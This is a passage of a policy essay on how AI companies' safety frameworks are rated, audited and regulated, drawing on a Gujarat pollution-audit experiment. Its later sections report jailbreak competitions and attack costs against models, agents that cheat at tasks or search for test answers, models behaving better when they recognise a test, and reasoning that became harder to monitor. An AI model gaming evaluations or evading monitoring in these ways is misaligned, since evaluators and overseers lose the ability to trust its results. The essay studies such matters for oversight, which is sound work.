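| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
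| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Most of the improvement in the leaders' grades came between the first two editions. The institute reworked its indicators between them, so the companies may have improved less than their grades did. The indicators have changed less since then, with 33 in the July 2025 edition and 37 in the edition a year later, and scores have risen slowly. The average score of the seven companies graded in both of those editions rose from 1.40 to 1.47, on a scale where a C is worth 2. Without xAI, the average rose from 1.43 to 1.60. Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 to 2.66.

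Some grade changes in the table mean almost nothing. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3 (the report's text still lists a C+). DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year, without ever publishing a safety framework. That looks more like uncertainty among the graders than two reversals in DeepSeek's conduct.

xAI's fall is larger, and part of it may come from silence. The company had answered the institute's earlier surveys but didn't answer this one. Between July 2025 and July 2026, its grade for governance fell from a C- to an F, and its grade for information sharing fell from a C+ to a D. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, which makes up three of the four governance indicators, so a company that doesn't reply leaves the graders with little to go on. Reviewers had other complaints about xAI,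 though, including that they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Participation in the Index's survey hasn't grown. Five of eight companies answered it for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune, and five of nine answered the next one. Poor grades haven't persuaded the rest to cooperate, and at least one company with a poor grade stopped cooperating. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework doesn't suit how the company develops AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

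The Index covers both companies' whistleblowing policies and their conduct, which often doesn't match the policies. Reviewers praised some policies for offering several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones, and for covering breaches of the company's own safety framework. The same policies scored close to zero on how the company would investigate a report. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. They cited, among other examples, complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and an allegation that OpenAI wrongly fired an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. A single allegation doesn't show that a policy has failed, but since the reviewers found a mismatch at four companies, it is hard to treat a good policy as a sign that a company treats whistleblowers well.

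The highest ratings do seem to reflect stronger safeguards. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's held, while Google's and xAI's were each broken for under $300. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the two best scores from SaferAI. With four companies, the top two would match by chance one time in six, so this is only mild evidence. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the ratings caused the stronger safeguards, since a company that takes safety seriously will probably write a better framework anyway.

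### Weaker promises to pause

While the frameworks became fuller, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level. Some now make their promises conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks "across the board".

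All four of these companies also got better grades for their frameworks. That is possible because a pledge to pause is one graded item among many, so a company can gain more by adding detail about threats, testing and reporting than it loses by softening the pledge. The pledge may still matter more than the added detail, because a company that honours it could lose its place in the market, whereas writing a longer description of a threat only takes some staff time.

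The economic theory of announced tests would predict something like this, but it doesn't fully explain why the companies made the pledges. Perhaps a pause seemed remote in 2023, when no model was near the danger levels, so the promise didn't yet require them to give anything up. By 2026, several models had reached levels that their developers considered too dangerous for unrestricted release.

A promise that depends on competitors can weaken over time without anyone breaking it. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself a tenth more risk than the other's latest model poses. After eight releases the risk has more than doubled, although both companies have kept to their rule. Stelling and colleagues describe the same danger in general terms. They also present a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that a careful company may lose ground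 if it keeps to a fixed limit and its rivals don't.

The companies are still open to a pause under certain conditions. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three said that several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could check. None offered to stop first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause.

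### Anthropic's third Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the safeguards for that level were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

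*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If Anthropic stopped development alone, it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety as well as for its business. So it turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from theft. GovAI stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards.

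The argument against pausing alone is convenient for the company making it, but it has some merit. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes its customers, the world may end up with more dangerous models. This depends on how much a leading company's pause would influence governments and rivals, which nobody has tested. The argument also gets stronger whenever another company uses it, because that company is then less likely to pause.

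A unilateral pledge is meant to bind a company before pressure arrives, so it has little value if the company can withdraw it once the pressure comes. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in version 2.2 of the old policy that already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own model would then add little extra risk. Version 2.2 earned the highest score in SaferAI's study.

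Anthropic handled the change more openly than xAI and Google DeepMind handled theirs. Stelling and colleagues, who finished scoring before the new version came out, credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for it. Critics can dispute those reasons, but the promise is still weaker than it was.

Under the new policy, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which outsiders can check. The report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company has decided to continue. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of its safety plans. The policy includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. METR (2026) has reviewed one section of the February report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. It published one version of its review that covers the section as Anthropic first sent it and another that allows for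 changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and it told readers to rely on the first.

An outside check took place, and changes to the report apparently followed. That is more than Anthropic's old pledge to pause had produced, because nobody could observe whether the company would keep it until a pause was required. However, reviews can only describe a danger that a pause would temporarily remove, so for critics who want to limit what companies build, no number of reports will replace the lost pledge.

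Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. With revisions this frequent, a rater who grades twice a year may be grading a version the company has already replaced.

### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, covering areas such as outside testing, marking AI-generated content and protecting models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues, some of whom also work on the Transparency Index, scored how well the companies had kept these commitments.

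The companies averaged a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Wang and her colleagues scored companies only on what they had disclosed, so the 11 that had published nothing about protecting their models from theft may have had undisclosed defences. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a company can say that an outsider has checked its defences without explaining how to get past them.

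OpenAI scored 83% against the White House commitments and 33% in SaferAI's study. These ratings can both be sound, because the commitments were fairly general and OpenAI had agreed to them, whereas SaferAI measured companies against nuclear power and aviation.

Promises to a president are about as public as safety criteria can be, and companies had at least several months to act on them. The results suggest that publicity is enough to prompt considerable visible activity at the largest companies, but much less at the others. The results can't show how much of that activity would have happened without the promises.

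AI Lab Watch tried to follow companies' behaviour more continuously. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it along with a second site, AI Safety Claims, which examined what companies say about the safety of their models. He last updated both in September 2025. The Index still draws on his record of companies' safety research, but its staff have to add research published since then. This kind of checking takes a lot of work because someone has to read every document closely, and it can easily stop when it depends on one person.

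### Other reasons for the changes

Even where a framework did improve, the published ratings may have had little to do with it, because companies may have been responding to laws. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in American states and the European Union, and California already requires large developers to publish a framework.

Stelling and colleagues had criticised all twelve companies for not saying how much harm they would accept. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines the risks it covers as including more than 50 deaths from one incident or a billion dollars in damage. California's law uses the same two figures, so the definition seems to have come from the statute. It addresses only half of the criticism, because SaferAI wants a company to state the probability it would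 accept as well as the severity.

The pattern across companies fits this explanation too. The Index applied the same criteria to nine companies. The five that have published frameworks all belong to American groups, which are subject to California's law. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, haven't published any. But the law can't fully explain the pattern, because several of the American frameworks are older than it is, and Mistral hasn't published one even though it is subject to European rules. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Mistral also promised to publish a framework, but two years later it still hadn't.

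The two influences are hard to separate because laws and ratings use similar criteria. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's code of practice, so a company that followed the code could score higher on SaferAI's scale without ever reading it. Raters may also influence lawmakers, in which case the criteria would have affected companies indirectly, through legislation. How much the laws will achieve is still uncertain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing its law will matter well beyond the state.

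Competition explains the weaker pledges better than anything a rater did. Anthropic cites it as the reason for its own change. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point about the industry to Fortune in December 2025, blaming a lack of regulation for letting the race between companies override safety. If both are right, ratings may have pushed companies toward safety while competition pushed them harder away from it. The grades would look roughly the same if ratings had no effect at all.

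Companies can also object that the raters want more than safe conduct. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another indicator covers a company's stance on AI regulation, and the panel includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for such regulation. A company could run careful tests, protect its whistleblowers and still think a particular bill was badly written.

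The grades still have some value, and lobbying against safety rules is relevant to how responsible a company is. The superintelligence indicator also has little effect on the overall score. If the experts weigh all the indicators in its domain equally, going from no marks to full marks on it adds about 0.07 points. But Anthropic finished only 0.04 points short of a B-, which would have been the highest grade the institute has ever given. Signing the statement and changing nothing else could raise a company's score by more than Anthropic's rose in the year to July 2026.

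No study isolates the effect of publishing safety criteria on AI companies. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines a related question, using public evidence to study how companies responded to outside evaluations. SaferAI could get closer to an answer by publishing its advice on a randomly chosen half of its criteria and withholding the other half for a year. If companies' safety frameworks then improved more on the published half, publication would be the likely cause. The experiment would still measure only what companies wrote, and checking whether they had done it would require access inside the companies.

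## Audits, inspections and withheld test questions

Somebody has to inspect a company to find out whether it does what its documents describe, and that inspector may have reasons to report what the company wants to hear. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers left the published standards alone and changed how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised.

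### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The pollution limits are public, and the plant knows the date of each visit. Under the original system, the plant also chose and paid the auditor.

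Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
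- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, arriving without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

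Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was usually less than the cost of taking samples and analysing them in a laboratory, so some auditors had probably skipped the measurements. Engineers who repeated readings at these plants found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked suspicious.

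The new system cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. This drop was modest. If readings followed a bell curve, it would move a typical plant past about eight of every hundred others. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit.

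This is rare evidence that better checking improved conduct as well as documents. Plants in both groups knew the standards and the audit dates, so secrecy about either can't explain the difference. Under the new system, only the choice of readings the engineers would repeat and the timing of those repeats were kept secret.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked could still invent the readings, and one who is checked but relies on plants for work still benefits from a reputation for leniency. An evaluator who copies only one part may therefore not get the same result.

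### What AI audits have in common with the old system

The old system had many safeguards, but they achieved little. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for filing a false report. Requiring an AI auditor to be qualified and independent may achieve just as little if the company can choose a more lenient auditor the next year.

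AI companies usually choose who tests their models before release. Money may matter less than it did in Gujarat, since OpenAI says that METR and the government institutes have no financial ties to it. But these testers still depend on the company for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but testers who need a company's permission have a reason not to annoy it. Unlike a central fund, a legal right of access would solve that problem.

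Assigning auditors at random requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of groups can competently test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Experts also change employers. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law, by Singer and colleagues, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state agency that receives AI incident reports. One of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it would be to find an auditor with no past or future connection to the companies, though they don't discredit the report.

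AI test results are also harder to reproduce than pollution readings, which should be similar when two engineers sample the same chimney. Two teams testing the same model may honestly get different results because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. A second team could instead rerun some of the first team's recorded tests on the same version of the model. That would expose invented or selectively reported results, but not tests that were too weak.

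### State laws that make a company's promises binding

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the published criteria into law. Their laws use the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The table compares them with the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | What becomes public | Who checks | Can a company lower its exposure by promising less? |
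|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company's safety framework and reports on its models | The state, with no compulsory audit | Yes, as long as it covers the required topics |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A more detailed framework | The state, with no compulsory audit | Yes, though vague wording is riskier |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The framework, reports on models, and audit results under rules set by the law | From 2028, an outside auditor hired by the company, as well as the state | Yes, because the auditor checks compliance |
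| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | A code of practice with common requirements, while incident reports go to the AI Office | The AI Office, and outside evaluators brought in by the company | Only partly, because the code sets some minimums |

California's SB 53 makes the commitments in a large developer's safety framework legally binding. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for employees of AI companies, that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. The law counts a developer as large if it made more than $500 million in the previous year and has used a very large amount of computing power to train a model. Any large developer therefore makes $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, in less than a day.

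Amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A $1 million fine probably won't persuade a company to delay a major release by six weeks, although fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit could harm the company's reputation much more than the fine would harm its finances.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company's framework contains 20 firm promises, each with a 5% chance of being broken in a given year. The company should expect about one violation a year. If it changes "will" to "may" in half of them, it should expect about one every two years, without changing its conduct. SaferAI gives higher ratings for firm promises, but SB 53 makes breaking them more expensive. A company that pays attention to both might write firmly about practices it already follows and vaguely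 about everything else.

Singer and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. They say that early choices, including how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape the system for years. They also say that California needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI models, in effect admitting that verification is the less developed half of the approach. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow. But those audits would only have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols.

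New York's RAISE Act is similar, but Kodama and Chen report that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. More detail should make it easier to see when a company breaks a promise, but the promise itself can still be weak. For example, a framework could describe in detail an outside test that lasts only one afternoon.

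### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits. Its law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to use the time to build up their compliance programmes. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from companies' own documents to independent verification.

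Illinois requires the company to hire the auditor itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. This was also the weakest feature of Gujarat's old audit system. Fines are a little higher than in California, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Those rules could help a great deal, because an auditor with a right to see records doesn't need the company's goodwill to do the job.

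Illinois could adopt more of Gujarat's approach before 2028. Companies could pay a fixed fee into a state fund, and the state could assign each one an auditor from an approved list. A second team could then recheck a random fifth of the findings in every audit. Rechecking only a fifth of the companies would work poorly, because the law covers so few that most auditors would go years without a check.

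Even an honest audit will have limited value if the company commits to little in its framework. Suppose one company promises to give outside testers six weeks and gives them five, while another promises to consult outsiders "as appropriate" and consults nobody. An auditor who checks only compliance will fault the first and may pass the second. Customers who hear that an independent auditor approved the second company's practices could be worse informed than if there had been no audit. The auditor could reduce this danger by reporting separately on how much the framework requires.

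### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Office can check whether companies keep their promises, and since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to station EU safety teams inside the companies.

Most of the leading American companies have signed the code of practice that gives them a presumption of compliance. Kodama and Chen explain that these companies are supposed to bring in qualified outside evaluators for new models. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days, and says they should have enough staff and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few safeguards. Together, these requirements would rule out the six-week login with a tight limit on queries. But a company doesn't have to bring in outsiders for a model considered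 "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and it has an obvious interest in describing its models that way.

A company can't easily reduce its exposure by refusing to sign the EU's code. Meta didn't sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies, and according to the EU's guidelines, such companies may receive more requests for information and access. The incentive is the opposite in California, where a company that commits to less has less to answer for. The code also sets some minimums, such as requiring every signatory to protect its models against theft by insiders and by outsiders who don't work for a government.

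The EU and California also differ on which incidents companies should report. A signatory must tell the AI Office within five days if someone steals its model. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, according to Kodama and Chen's summary. A record of thefts would be a useful outcome measure, though in both places it would rely on companies' own reports.

Companies still supply many of the definitions that the AI Office enforces, and Martino Lena gives another example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. The company disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. It said it was relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment (roughly, whether the model shares its developers' intentions) and wouldn't accept any further loss of monitorability. An inspector with full access could confirm all of this and still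 not know whether the release should have gone ahead. The office has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will handle such cases.

### Public standards with private test questions

An evaluator can publish a standard for a model's behavior without revealing the test questions. For example, the standard might be that a model refuses to help anyone make a chemical weapon. A developer that knows the test questions could train the model to refuse those and little else. If the questions are private, the developer's best chance of passing is to build safeguards that work on dangerous requests in general.

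Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes the tracker's results on 17 benchmarks but keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to get past the safeguards of anonymous models. In the November competition, more than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The competitions supply the tracker with new attacks, so Gray Swan doesn't have to rely on the same ones every year.

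One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. A company can't lower its models' cheating rates by rewriting a policy. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

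*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the research firm Artificial Analysis, describes a safety index that combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether a model's refusals hold up against common ways of getting round them. The index also gives models credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top. If refusing harmful requests counted twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refused everything would score 67%, while one that made the right choice 90% of the time on both kinds of request would score 90%.

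If a model does well on the four public tests and badly on the fifth, its developer may have trained it on the public questions. But the fifth test is also harder, so the gap could appear without any gaming. Artificial Analysis could distinguish these two explanations by writing new, private questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

The index deliberately covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and omits areas such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer. Industry partners helped choose these harms, and the firm developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build AI models. This mild form of negotiated governance probably does little harm while the index covers only clear cases, but it could matter more as the firm expands into contested ones.

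### A minimum standard that companies can study

FAR.AI, the research organisation that tested four leading models' safeguards in July 2026, published its standard before any law required it to. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a list of attacks a model should withstand, all of which other developers already defend against in their own products. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a reusable attack, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology.

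For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker. Against some models, an expert could find about ten times as many working attacks.

A developer that studies the standard and blocks every attack on it has made its model harder to misuse in those ways, so preparing for this test isn't necessarily gaming it. Similarly, a restaurant that buys a colder fridge to pass an inspection keeps its food colder. But the developer may block only those attacks. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It kept some attacks back so it could later check whether new defences also work against attacks that developers haven't been able to study.

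### What model tests leave out

These tests measure models, not a company's safety practices. Gray Swan found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while InternetUA reports 62.8% for the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company developed all three under the same executives, safety framework and whistleblowing policy. A test of one model therefore reveals little about how a company will handle the next, and none of these tests can show whether it would delay a release or listen to a worried employee. They also cover only models that outsiders can use, so a company could be running a more dangerous one internally.

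A developer can record private test questions whenever an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's computers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a rule that signatories won't store or analyse the contents of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. It also reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators access with settings that prevent the company from keeping their questions. Evaluators have to trust Anthropic to apply these settings, but an auditor with access to its systems could check whether it does.

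Models may also look for the answers. The AI Security Institute notes that, in its cybersecurity tests, models have searched online for existing solutions and tried to find out how they would be scored. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five of the leading models the institute tested took forbidden shortcuts. InternetUA reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Evaluators who withhold questions from a company therefore also have to protect them from the company's model.

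A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of the report's limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. Keeping questions private doesn't solve this problem if they still look like test questions.

### Changing some of the questions

An evaluator that rates companies rather than models could also withhold some of its questions, though this would make its results harder to compare from one edition to the next. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry group MLCommons, argues for fixed criteria. MLCommons tests each system with and without an attack and applies the same criteria both times, so that any difference in the results must come from the attack.

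Publishing some questions and withholding others would keep most of that advantage. The evaluator could write 40 questions, publish 30 chosen at random and keep the other ten for the day of the assessment. The random choice should make the two sets about equally hard. If a company scores 75% on the published questions and 55% on the withheld ones, it has probably prepared for the particular questions and not for the subject. With only ten withheld questions, though, a gap of a few points would not be evidence of this.

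Surprise questions can also be unfair. A large company can assign twenty people to find an answer quickly, while a start-up may have only one person, who also has other work. The evaluator can reduce this problem by asking for information a careful company should already have on record, such as who approved its last release and what objections they heard. A government also can't fairly fine a company for breaking a secret rule, so hidden questions suit tests and ratings much better than laws.

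### Opening files at random

Suppose an auditor publishes every question but not which evidence it will check. The company being audited makes 40 important safety decisions a year, each of which should leave a complete file, and the auditor opens eight of the files at random.

| Number of faked files among the 40 | Chance that the auditor opens at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 10 | 92% |

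Sampling is therefore likely to catch repeated lapses but miss a single one. A company's most dangerous decision may be a single lapse, so the auditor should always open the files on major releases and sample only the rest. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every fake it opens. If it recognises only half, the company is much less likely to be caught for each faked file, and the economic theory of faking suggests that reading files more closely may then do more good than opening more of them.

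The main drawback is confidentiality. The files may describe how to get past a model's safeguards or where a company's defences against theft are weak, and publishing them could cause the harm that the safety practice is meant to prevent. An auditor therefore has to read them in private, and the public has to trust the auditor. But the auditor could publish, without revealing any secrets, how many files it opened, how many were complete and how many contained a warning that nobody had answered. These numbers would be comparable across companies if every auditor counted in the same way.

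The company can know the date of the visit, since surprise made little difference in the Danish hospital trial. But it shouldn't know which files the auditor will open, because it could easily tidy up those few beforehand.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees know things that are never written down, such as whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date. An auditor could choose which employees to interview and speak to them without their managers present. The answers are hard to compare between companies, since one team may complain about a missed meeting and another may put up with much worse. Anonymity is also difficult in a small field. If only five people test a model for biological dangers, their managers can probably guess which of them spoke.

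A company can't easily defend itself against an anonymous accusation, and some accusations will be mistaken or malicious. Auditors can therefore use interviews mainly to decide which records to inspect. If an employee reports that a test lasted two days instead of two weeks, auditors can find out from the access logs whether that is true.

Stationing evaluators inside companies, as Hungary and Amodei suggest, would give them many more chances to hear such things, but it would also put them in daily contact with the people they are judging. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least part of this bias, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Rotating the evaluators every few months would help,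 though it would remove people who have just learned how the company works.

Whistleblowing may reveal dangers that nobody has put on a list, because it doesn't depend on an evaluator asking the right question. The California State Assembly recounts that in 2024, current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. SB 53 now protects employees responsible for managing risk who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. Whistleblowers can sue if the company retaliates, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

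Late amendments removed contractors from the law's coverage, though they may see problems that permanent staff don't. The protected channels also exclude journalists and groups that rate AI companies, so an outside rater may never hear about a report.

Vague safety frameworks also weaken whistleblowing. In California, the law protects any employee who reports their company to the government because they reasonably believe it has broken its own framework. If a company promised six weeks of outside testing, an employee can report a launch after five, but if it promised only to test "as appropriate", the employee might have no broken promise to report. The law would then probably protect only employees who work in risk management and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's actions pose a serious danger.
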